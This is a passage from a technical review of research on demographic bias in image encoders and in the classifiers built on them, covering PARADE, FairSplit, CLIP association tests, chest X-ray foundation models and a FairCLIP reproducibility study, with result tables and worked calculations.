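Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) varied the first stage of training instead, in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They trained one version of a network on synthetic chest scans with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, and another on synthetic scans with the same uneven mix as the real data. They then fine-tuned both versions on between 1% and 100% of 58,499 real images. At every amount of real data, the version trained first on the uneven mix scored roughly 0.12 lower on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

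So tens of thousands of new images did not remove the difference, but the real images were uneven and came from only 588 patients. The image generator had also been trained on the scans later used as the test set. This may have favoured the balanced version, which contained more synthetic images of the rarer kinds of patient.

Uneven or one-sided new data also limit two other studies. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unbalanced data reduced but did not remove the class imbalance inherited from a large pretrained model, while methods that keep the model's own weights fixed preserved it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one component of an image network responded mainly to text stamped in the corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning, it still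 did so in 121 of the 123. They attribute this to the stamps still predicting disease in the new data, so training did not discourage this response. Switching the component off did not affect the diagnoses of those images more than others, so it is unclear whether the component matters for decisions.

Frozen encoders don't always pass on a measurable bias. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used ten versions of CLIP, a family of encoders trained on images with captions. They froze each one and trained a small network to connect it to a frozen language model, which then answered questions about pictures or described them. In 28 comparisons, they found no significant correlation between bias in the encoder and bias in the answers or descriptions. After training, the connected embeddings were also much more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.940 to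 0.994. But with only ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of balancing the encoder's data, in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They trained pairs of encoders on chest X-rays, one on the natural mix of patients and the other on a race-balanced subset, then froze them and fitted logistic regression for 13 findings. Balancing changed the racial gap in false positives in only 15 of 78 comparisons, widening it in 7 and narrowing it in 8. The encoders in these pairs all started from DINOv3, so the balanced ones may have retained associations from its training. But significant racial gaps in false positives also appeared with an encoder whose weights were random, which could not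 have learned any associations.

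## Whether a fairer embedding gives fairer decisions

Researchers can try to make an embedding fairer by balancing the encoder's training images, or by keeping the same images and changing what the encoder learns from them. If bias passes from an embedding to the decisions built on it, making the embedding fairer should also make the classifier fairer. Some researchers have tested this by altering encoders, while others have kept encoders unchanged and looked for correlations between bias in the embedding and results on tasks.

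### PARADE and its two embeddings

Dullerud and colleagues proposed a remedy, partial attribute de-correlation (PARADE), in the same paper as their bird and car experiments. A PARADE encoder has two output layers on a shared network. One layer produces a class embedding, which places images of the same person or species close together. The other produces an attribute embedding, which does the same for images that share a sensitive attribute, such as skin tone. After training, the developer discards the attribute embedding and releases the class embedding.

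The training loss has three parts:

L = L_class + α·L_attribute − ρ·c.

L_class and L_attribute use the same metric-learning loss, such as the triplet loss, but L_class forms its triplets from classes and L_attribute forms them from attribute groups. The remaining part, c, measures how much the two embeddings have in common:

c = ‖z_class ⊙ ξ(z_attribute)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number and ξ is a small extra network. Training adjusts ξ to make c as large as possible, so ξ learns to pick out whatever the two embeddings share. The encoder receives the same training signal with its sign reversed, so its weights change in the direction that makes c smaller.

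The separation is only partial because L_attribute also trains the shared network to represent the attribute. The researchers tried a grid of values for α and ρ and chose the pair with the best score for the worst-off group.

### Smaller gaps in the embedding, larger gaps in the classifier

The table compares ordinary training with PARADE, using averages over three runs. The embedding gap is measured in Recall@1, except on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), where it is measured in NMI because many people appear in only one photograph. ArcFace is a loss that compares each face with a learned centre for each person.

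| Data and attribute | Loss | Embedding gap, ordinary | Embedding gap, PARADE | Classifier | Accuracy gap, ordinary | Accuracy gap, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, skin tone | Margin | 0.122 | 0.085 | Logistic regression | 0.082 | 0.131 |
| CelebA, skin tone | ArcFace | 0.128 | 0.135 | Logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Birds, plumage colour | Margin | 0.176 | 0.172 | Logistic regression | 0.153 | 0.163 |
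| Birds, plumage colour | Triplet | 0.195 | 0.172 | Logistic regression | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| LFW, race | Margin | 0.048 | 0.041 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| LFW, race | Margin | 0.048 | 0.041 | Random forest | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| LFW, race | ArcFace | 0.057 | 0.048 | Random forest | 0.038 | 0.040 |

In five of the seven rows, the two gaps moved in opposite directions. Most of the changes are small, and many are within the variation between runs. In the top row, both changes exceed that variation. PARADE cut the embedding gap by almost a third and increased the classifier's gap by more than half.

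The paper presents PARADE more favourably, partly because it also counts macro-averaged precision and recall. On the bird data with the triplet loss, for example, the recall gap fell from 0.337 to 0.276, but the accuracy gap, which macro averaging doesn't distort, barely changed.

The researchers attribute the CelebA result to the dataset having few faces with the darkest of the six skin tones. They suggest that the encoder has too few examples to learn to tell these faces apart by other features, and that the decorrelation stops it from using skin tone. They propose combining PARADE with oversampling of these faces.

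Their results without the darkest tone support part of this explanation. With PARADE, the accuracy gap between the three lightest tones and the other two dark tones fell from 0.018 to 0.011, and the Recall@1 gap went from 0.005 to −0.035. The full gap compares the average of the three light tones with the average of all three dark tones, so the gap between the light tones and the darkest tone alone can be calculated from the full gap and the gap without that tone. For accuracy, it is 3 × 0.131 − 2 × 0.011 = 0.37 with PARADE and 0.21 with ordinary training. For Recall@1, it fell slightly with PARADE, from 0.36 to 0.33.

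Besides harming the darkest tone, PARADE lowered accuracy on the lightest tone from 0.783 to 0.578 and overall accuracy from 0.831 to 0.692. In the embedding, the recall@1 gap between light and dark tones narrowed only because the light tones lost more than the three dark tones, which fell by roughly two or three points, to about 0.76.

A likely reason is that a person's skin tone is largely fixed. An embedding that identifies people perfectly therefore also reveals their skin tone, apart from errors in estimating it, and removing that information makes people harder to recognise. Species and plumage colour are linked in the same way, though overall accuracy on the birds fell only from 0.815 to 0.812.

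The CelebA classifier also lost far more accuracy than expected from the drop in overall Recall@1, from 0.922 to 0.885. PARADE concentrated the embeddings' variation in fewer directions, raising the uniformity score from 0.237 to 0.336. This might explain the extra loss, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has trouble using small-scale differences. Refitting the classifier with a weaker penalty would test this.

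A small gap can also mean that a system works badly for everyone. With the N-pair loss and no PARADE, the accuracy gap on CelebA was 0.006, but the classifier identified only 1.7% of the faces. ArcFace without PARADE was a better choice, with an accuracy gap of 0.069 and an overall accuracy of 0.890, even though its Recall@1 gap was slightly larger than the margin loss's.

These experiments don't show how balanced data would have affected the CelebA classifier. The paper describes balanced training data for the second stage only in the experiments with rare bird species and car models.

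### Setting aside the numbers that reveal gender

*FairSplit*, a paper from October 2026, had more success with a different approach. Its method sorts the numbers in an embedding into a Fair Space, which the classifier receives, and a Sensitive Space, which it doesn't. For each number j, the method compares how much that number varies within classes, V_class, with how much it varies within groups, V_group:

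b_j = V_group / (V_class + V_group).

The method smooths b_j over training and gives the number to the classifier if the smoothed value is above 0.5. Suppose the task is to recognise smiling, and one number averages 0 for unsmiling faces and 1 for smiling ones, with a variance of 0.2 around each average. If half the women and half the men are smiling, the variance within each gender is 0.45, so b_j is 0.69 and the classifier gets this number. If the number separated women from men in the same way, b_j would be 0.31 and the method would set it aside.

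Most numbers in an ordinary embedding mix the two kinds of information, so training also has to separate them. It measures statistical dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which in the version used here is zero only if two quantities are independent. The loss penalises dependence between the Fair Space and the group, and rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and the group. Other terms keep each class compact in the Fair Space and each group compact in the Sensitive Space.

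The researchers then tested whether a Fair Space learned for one task would help with another, in three steps:

1. They froze three encoders (two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2) and computed embeddings of CelebA faces.
2. On top of each encoder, they trained a small network with a 256-number output to recognise high cheekbones, using gender labels to split the output.
3. They fixed that network and the split, and trained a new linear classifier on the Fair Space to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels.

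For comparison, they trained the same small network without the fairness terms and gave the new classifier all 256 numbers. The table shows the results for predicting youth, averaged over five runs. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks young people above others. The other columns show gaps between women and men, in percentage points. The score gap (ABCC in the paper) is the difference between the two groups' score distributions, averaged over all cut-offs. The equalized-odds figure is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

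| Encoder | Numbers used | Average precision | Demographic parity | Score gap | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | All 256 | 96.5% | 21.4 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 23.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Fair Space (174) | 93.1% | 9.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | All 256 | 96.6% | 23.4 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 29.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Fair Space (168) | 93.6% | 12.2 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
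| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | All 256 | 95.2% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 7.3 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Fair Space (166) | 90.9% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

Every gap shrank for every encoder, and the equalized-odds gap fell by between 71% and 80%. Average precision also fell, by three to four points. The smaller gaps are good evidence that changing an embedding can make later decisions fairer, even when the person training the classifier has no group labels. The transfer was still fairly easy, because both tasks used the same collection of faces and the same sensitive attribute.

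The classifiers' training data were not balanced across combinations of gender and age, so balancing them might have removed some of these gaps without changing the embedding. Another experiment in the paper suggests this is true of the demographic parity gap. The researchers kept one CLIP encoder frozen and resampled the faces so that the share of people smiling differed between women and men by 5 to 45 percentage points.

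| Difference in share smiling | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, Fair Space | Average precision lost with Fair Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

A perfect classifier would have a parity gap equal to the difference in how often women and men smile. Ordinary training gives a gap of almost that size, so nearly all of it reflects the labels rather than anything the encoder added. If women and men had smiled equally often, ordinary training would probably have produced a parity gap close to zero. The paper doesn't report how the gaps in error rates changed in this experiment.

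The Fair Space still contains information about gender. On frozen CLIP embeddings, a linear probe predicted gender from it with 50% to 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but a small neural network reached 89% to 97%. The split therefore mainly prevents linear classifiers from predicting gender.

The researchers also trained a non-linear classifier together with the encoder and the split. On the task of predicting which CelebA faces annotators had called attractive, its parity gap fell from 53.7 to 23.1 points, while the linear classifier's fell from 52.8 to 18.3. They did not train a new non-linear classifier on a Fair Space that was already fixed, which is what someone who downloads an encoder would have.

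### Correlations in models with no further training

Two studies from 2025 looked for a link between bias and results in models that match images with text. Their image and text encoders share one embedding space, so these models can label or retrieve pictures without a trained classifier. To label a photograph, the model ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to the photograph's.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied three such models, including CLIP and BLIP-2. They used photographs of Asian, Black and White men and women, and blended faces within each group to get 1,000 images per group. To measure bias in the embedding, they compared each face with sentences containing 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words:

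bias = (average cosine similarity to pleasant − average cosine similarity to unpleasant) / standard deviation of all 50 similarities.

If a face has an average similarity of 0.20 to the pleasant sentences and 0.24 to the unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its score is −0.8. For each face, the researchers then had the model retrieve the 500 closest of about 20,000 sentences, and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant the words in those sentences were. They also ran similar tests from text to images and measured which groups appeared in the results.

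Across 114 analyses, the rank correlation between bias in the embedding and bias in the retrieved items averaged 0.83 (standard deviation 0.10). The correlation was higher in larger and better-performing models, and less consistent for under-represented groups.

A high correlation is not surprising, because both measures depend on the distances between the same faces and similar sentences in the same embedding space, with no training in between. Ghate and colleagues respond that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength differs between groups, but they acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causation. There is also no correct word to retrieve, so the study can't measure a gap in accuracy. The correlations are across individual images or texts within a model, so they don't show whether a model with less bias overall would make fairer decisions.

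Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 versions of CLIP with one another. The models ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and covered 26 training datasets. The researchers ran 26 association tests, each measuring whether one group of images or texts was closer to pleasant concepts than another. They then correlated the results with the models' performance on 35 image tasks, again without further training.

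Models that associated flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects tended to perform better (r = 0.56), as did those that favoured musical instruments over weapons (r = 0.78). For gender, a positive score meant that the model associated women with pleasantness more than men. The correlations with performance were −0.51 and −0.27 in two versions of the test, so better models tended to lean more towards men. The weaker correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation between models.

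These figures relate bias to overall performance, and don't show whether the more biased models had larger gaps between groups. Some of the associations may reflect competence, since a model that has learned what weapons are will probably also have learned that people find them unpleasant. In the study, the choice of training dataset best predicted a model's bias, while architecture made little difference. Datasets that developers had filtered with a neural network to improve performance tended to produce more bias.

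Research on language models has often found only a weak link between bias in a model and bias in its results after further training. Ghate and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. Cao and colleagues found a weak correlation on tasks with supervised training, and Steed and colleagues found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results.

Studies of images have found similar results. Ghate and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues that found no consistent correlation in fine-tuned vision-language models. Ramos and colleagues found no significant correlation when they trained a small network between frozen CLIP encoders and a language model. The link may well weaken when a trained component sits between the embedding and the output, but these studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

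### Which measures predict a classifier's gap

No measure of the embedding in these studies reliably predicts the size of a trained classifier's accuracy gap. The experiment with rare bird species allows a small test. The table gives the correlation between each embedding gap and each classifier's accuracy gap across the seven unbalanced encoders, calculated from Dullerud and colleagues' published averages.

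| Gap in the embedding | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.40 | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| NMI | 0.15 | 0.43 | −0.23 |

With only seven encoders, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and none does. But including the seven balanced controls raises all three correlations for Recall@1 above 0.8, because the controls have almost no gap in either the embedding or the classifier. A large Recall@1 gap is therefore a good sign that the classifier will have some gap, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of that gap or which of several biased encoders is the fairest. The PARADE results are consistent with this, since among the usable CelebA encoders, the one with the smallest Recall@1 gap had the largest accuracy gap.

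A probe that tries to predict the group from an embedding is informative mainly when it fails. If no probe can detect the group, the total variation bound keeps every classifier's parity gap small. But a classifier may not use group information that a probe can detect. *FairSplit* compared ordinary training with eight fairness methods for predicting income from census records. With ordinary training, a linear probe predicted gender with 72% accuracy, and the parity gap was 19.4 points. With the seven methods other than FairSplit, the probe's accuracy was 69% to 80%, but the parity gap was only 0.7 to 6.1 points.

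A small parity gap did not mean equal error rates, either. Those seven methods raised the equal-opportunity gap from 9.3 points to between 21.8 and 34.2. With FairSplit, it was 8.2.

The number of dimensions in an embedding is also a poor predictor of how fair the decisions are. In the paper's theory, a smaller Fair Space tightens the limit on unfairness. But without the penalty on dependence between the Fair Space and gender, the Fair Space for predicting attractiveness shrank to an average of 25 of 512 dimensions, and the parity gap was still 51.7 points, about the same as with ordinary training.

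The distance between the groups' average embeddings, μ₁ and μ₂, has a firmer connection to a linear classifier's output. If the classifier's raw score is w·z + b, the difference between the groups' average scores is

w·(μ₁ − μ₂), which is at most ‖w‖·‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

This holds whatever data the classifier trained on. *FairSplit* proves a version for any number of classes and groups. In its tests on trained models, the limit was 2.0 times the actual gap for the census records, 2.4 times for CelebA, and 14.3 times for a set of criminal records in which the smallest group made up 5% of the people. The limit applies to average scores before any cut-off, so a classifier can satisfy it and still make far more mistakes on one group than on another.

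## Results on large pretrained encoders

Studies of downloadable pretrained encoders can rarely measure an excess gap because they lack a balanced control. Researchers can still keep the encoder fixed, change the mix of groups in the classifier's training data and see whether the results change. Alloula and colleagues built their study around this kind of test.

### When the mix of groups matters

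Their latent separation hypothesis is about images with the same label. If the embeddings of diseased lungs are similar for women and men, a classifier trained only on men should also work for women, and adding women to its training data should do little. If the embeddings differ, the classifier needs training examples of both.

To illustrate the idea, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Colour is irrelevant to this task, but the network can hardly do it without representing which digit an image shows. In the embedding, low digits were about twice as far from high ones as red digits were from green ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on fewer low digits, its accuracy on them fell sharply, but changing the share of red digits made almost no difference.

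For a more realistic test, they trained one network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection, and another to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They then retrained the last layer of each network on training sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They also repeated the test, retraining every layer.

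The table gives the slope of a line fitted to the results. The slope is the number of percentage points a group's accuracy gains as its share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images.

| Images | Groups | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
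| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Women or men | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Under or over 50 | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |

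When only the last layer was retrained, the mix of groups in the training data hardly mattered. For women and men in the X-rays, raising a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% made a difference of 0.1 points. The effects were much larger on skin lesions when every layer could change. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.2 or 0.3 points, but splitting the skin images at random, which should make no difference, gave a slope of −1.0. Effects of about a point on those images may therefore be noise.

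A linear fit also misses part of the pattern. When one group supplied less than a tenth of the images, the loss changed about twice as fast as it did overall, so the first few images of a missing group help the most.

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether balancing mainly helps groups that were scarce in the first round of training, groups on which the model did badly, or groups with few positive cases. None of these three explanations held for every dataset. Groups with lower initial accuracy gained more on the X-rays (r = 0.52) and on a set of online comments (r = 0.93), but not on the skin lesions.

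Separation in the embedding correlated with the benefit, measured by the loss, on all three datasets. It predicted the effect on accuracy less well. Frontal and side views were far apart in the embedding, yet their mix barely affected accuracy when the researchers trained only the last layer. For age in the skin images, a larger share lowered a group's loss more than for any other attribute, but the group's accuracy fell. When the researchers trained every layer, either by fine-tuning or from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. With only five to ten attributes per dataset, the lowest of these could easily be due to chance.

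They also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity by adding a penalty to the first round of training that pulled the groups' embeddings together within each class. Measured separation fell by 13% and the slope in accuracy fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed useful information, which would leave less for a better mix of groups to improve, so this is weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity.

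### The guarantee and how they measured separation

The theorem behind the hypothesis covers any two classifiers on the same frozen encoder. Let ε be a limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings within each class. Then, for each group a,

|Acc′(a) − Acc″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|,

where Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) are the two classifiers' accuracies on the group, and Acc′ and Acc″ are their overall accuracies. This is because each classifier's accuracy on a group lies within ε of its overall accuracy. If ε is 0.03 and rebalancing changes overall accuracy by 0.01, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.07. The accuracy gap between the groups can't exceed 0.03 either, so in this case there is little unfairness to repair.

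It is hard to check whether a real embedding meets this condition. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number in the embedding separately and averaged the distances, but small differences can add up across the whole embedding. Suppose two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers. The average distance is only 0.04, but the distance between the full embeddings is 0.83, and the best classifier could identify a person's group 92% of the time. So a low average doesn't show that ε is small. The observed correlations support the hypothesis better than the theorem does.

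### One layer on 16,000 chest X-rays

The researchers then tested two encoders that a hospital might download. CheXagent's encoder learned from X-rays paired with text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 learned from images alone. Each was trained on more than a million images. For each encoder, they trained a single classification layer on 16,000 MIMIC-CXR embeddings, again varying the share of each group.

Groups defined by how the image was taken were the furthest apart in both embeddings, followed by groups defined by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the training data by view or scanner type raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Across all the attributes, the correlation between how far apart the groups were and how sensitive the classifier was to the mix of groups in its training data was between 0.60 and 0.95.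 It was 0.78 when the researchers also trained a small set of added weights inside CheXagent's encoder.

These sets were balanced by group alone. In MIMIC-CXR, 35% of the images from portable scanners show an effusion, compared with 11% of those from fixed scanners. Changing the mix of scanners therefore also changes the share of positive cases, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with equal numbers for every combination of group and diagnosis.

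*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes a similar test by an encoder's developers. They trained disease classifiers on men only, women only or everyone, and tested them on each sex. With DINOv2, none of the differences was significant. For age, even the encoders that did best had significant differences in six of nine comparisons, although disease is also much more common in some age groups than in others.

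Such tests can show a user how much a better mix of training data would help, but not how large a gap between groups will remain. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the groups on which the original model was least accurate gained almost nothing from a larger share of the training data.

### Gaps on frozen medical encoders

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. They examined a proprietary encoder trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users can obtain its embeddings only through an online interface, so they have to treat the encoder as frozen.

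The researchers trained a linear classifier and two small neural networks on embeddings of 76,205 images from CheXpert. They balanced the test data, but not the training data, by resampling to correct for differences in race, age and disease rates. They measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups when the task was to identify X-rays with no abnormality, and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients when the task was to detect pleural effusion. These ranges cover all three classifiers, so a more flexible classifier made little difference.

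A 121-layer network trained directly on CheXpert had smaller gaps and better overall performance. It learned from the same uneven mix of patients as the classifiers, so it is not a balanced control. Its advantage may come from training on images and diagnoses from the hospital where CheXpert was collected.

Besides testing race-balanced encoders, Lotfinia and colleagues compared nine public encoders on the same 13 findings, including general ones such as CLIP and DINOv3. They weighted the training images by class but did not balance them by race or sex. Each classifier used one threshold for everyone, set to catch 80% of true cases.

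At each of two hospitals, none of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC. False positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, compared with the gap of about four that chance alone would produce.

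Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at that hospital, a typical classifier flagged 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients' X-rays without the finding and 28% of White patients'. It caught 50% of true cases in the first group and 70% in the second. This fits the earlier example in which one group's scores were shifted upwards, so separate thresholds could reduce the difference, though the researchers did not test this. Their results also do not show that the AUCs were equal, since a difference at that hospital typically had to exceed 0.08 to be significant, and the median difference was 0.06.

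The race-balanced encoders are close to a balanced control. The table shows the median racial difference in false positive rates, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Encoder | Difference |
|---|---|
| Public encoders | 0.092 |
| Further trained on the natural mix of patients | 0.089 |
| Further trained on a race-balanced subset | 0.096 |
| Random weights | 0.093 |

The excess gap is 0.089 − 0.096 = −0.007. The comparison is imperfect, because the balanced encoders trained on about 28,000 images and the others on about 180,000. But since the gap is just as large with random weights, what the encoder learned is unlikely to be the main cause. Other possible causes are the patients, the images, the classifier's own training data and the shared threshold.

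### Encoding a group and treating it unfairly

Some researchers consider an embedding biased if a person's group can be recovered from it. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, studied three networks trained on ImageNet. They trained linear probes to sort faces into 126 groups, each a combination of age, race and gender. They used up to 128 faces per group, so the probes' data were roughly balanced across groups.

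Probes on the middle layers of two of the networks were very accurate on the training faces but did poorly on new ones. The training accuracy is weak evidence because some layers supply about 100,000 numbers per face, and with fewer than 15,000 training faces, a probe can fit almost any labels. Age groups were the easiest to tell apart.

Krug and Stober point out that whether such differences do harm depends on the task. A lender's model should not distinguish applicants by race or gender, but a model that recommends medical treatment may need to. Their experiment involved no loans or treatments, so it can't show that any decision was unfair.

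Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used three frozen encoders to embed CheXpert images. They trained probes on these embeddings to predict patients' sex, race and age, and separate classifiers on the same embeddings to detect disease. They did not balance the disease classifiers' training data by group. They measured unfairness by underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays with a finding that the classifier labels as having none.

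With RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, the probe for sex had an AUC of 1.00, yet the underdiagnosis gap between women and men was close to zero. Age was a little harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.90, but the gaps between age groups were much larger.

The researchers then altered the embeddings to remove the information about age, race and sex that a linear model can use. The table shows the gaps for small neural networks trained on the original and the altered embeddings. Each gap compares a group with the largest group, which is people aged 60 to 80 for age and White patients for race.

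| Encoder | Group | Original gap | Gap after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| BiomedCLIP | 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| BiomedCLIP | 80 and over | −0.027 | 0.035 |
| BiomedCLIP | Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| RAD-DINO | Under 40 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| RAD-DINO | 40 to 60 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| RAD-DINO | Black patients | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The classifiers had therefore been using information linked to age in a way that harmed younger patients. The AUC for disease fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The evidence is weaker for race, because the confidence interval for the improvement with BiomedCLIP included zero. All the intervals are rough because each setting had only three runs.

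A likely explanation for the age gap is that young patients in the training data more often had clear X-rays, so the classifiers learned to treat youth as a sign of health. If so, balancing the data across combinations of age and diagnosis might have narrowed the gap without changing the embedding. Nobody has reported testing this on these encoders. The gaps also depend on the data. The same two encoders gave small gaps with a different pattern on X-rays from another hospital.

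In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for eight labels on MIMIC-CXR, using features from the encoder RAD-DINO. They balanced the test data by group but not the training data. Some classifiers used only the encoder's final embedding, and others combined information from four of its layers.

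Combining layers improved the AUC for every label, for example from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia, but it narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with an AUC of about 0.87 compared with 0.95 from the late ones. Yet the early layers produced some of the largest gaps, as did a set of evenly spaced layers from which race was easy to predict, so how strongly the layers encoded race did not reliably predict the size of the gaps.

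These probes also help to interpret the experiment on 16,000 X-rays. Gupta and colleagues predicted sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images with an AUC of 0.997. If the same is true of the related encoder that Alloula and colleagues used, images of women and men are almost completely separate in the full embedding, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Balancing by sex probably had little effect because the signs of disease are much the same in both sexes, so a classifier can learn them from either.

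*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the patient characteristics an embedding contains and those a linear classifier uses.

### A fairness method that did not replicate

In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced FairCLIP, a method for making CLIP fairer, and tested it on retinal scans, with glaucoma as the diagnosis. It fine-tunes CLIP on scans paired with clinical notes and adds a penalty when the similarity scores between scans and notes are distributed differently in one group than in the whole population.

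In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) first trained linear probes on frozen encoders, using 7,000 scans. The data were far from balanced, with one ethnic group making up 95.8% of the full collection and one language group 97.3%. However, the researchers describe race and gender as relatively balanced. With the original CLIP, the AUC was 73.5% for women and 80.1% for men. After ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder, the AUCs were 76.4% and 82.0%, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.4 points across three runs.

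A small standard deviation can be misleading here. The original CLIP's AUC for Spanish speakers was 81.8% with a standard deviation of zero, because the runs all used the same test patients. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the full collection, only about 54 of its 2,000 patients prefer a language other than English, so a different sample of patients could give a quite different AUC.

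The researchers then compared FairCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a separate FairCLIP model for each attribute. Each model classified scans by matching them to texts, without a trained classifier. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, FairCLIP | AUC, ordinary | AUC, FairCLIP |
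|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.1 ± 7.0 | 14.9 ± 3.3 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| Gender | 6.2 ± 6.5 | 9.4 ± 1.8 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.7 ± 2.0 |
| Ethnicity | 16.1 ± 5.6 | 11.4 ± 7.7 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 65.3 ± 4.2 |
| Language | 17.4 ± 11.5 | 9.3 ± 9.2 | 70.1 ± 1.6 | 64.2 ± 1.6 |

FairCLIP had a lower AUC in every row, and its effect on the gaps was inconsistent. Even the largest improvement, 8.1 points for language, was smaller than its standard error of about 8.5.

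The penalty brought groups' similarity scores closer to those of the whole population, as its designers intended. For Black patients, the distance fell from about 12,000 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 31. But the penalty compares patients without regard to diagnosis, so it does not require equal error rates. Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code differed from the published method and used the test data to select the final models. A corrected version did not consistently improve fairness or performance either.

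They also fine-tuned CLIP to recognise gender on FairFace, a face dataset designed to be balanced by race and gender. This is one of the few tests of a large encoder with training data roughly balanced by group, though fine-tuning could change every layer. The AUC was 95.0% for Black faces and 98.8% for White faces with ordinary fine-tuning, and 95.3% and 98.8% with FairCLIP.
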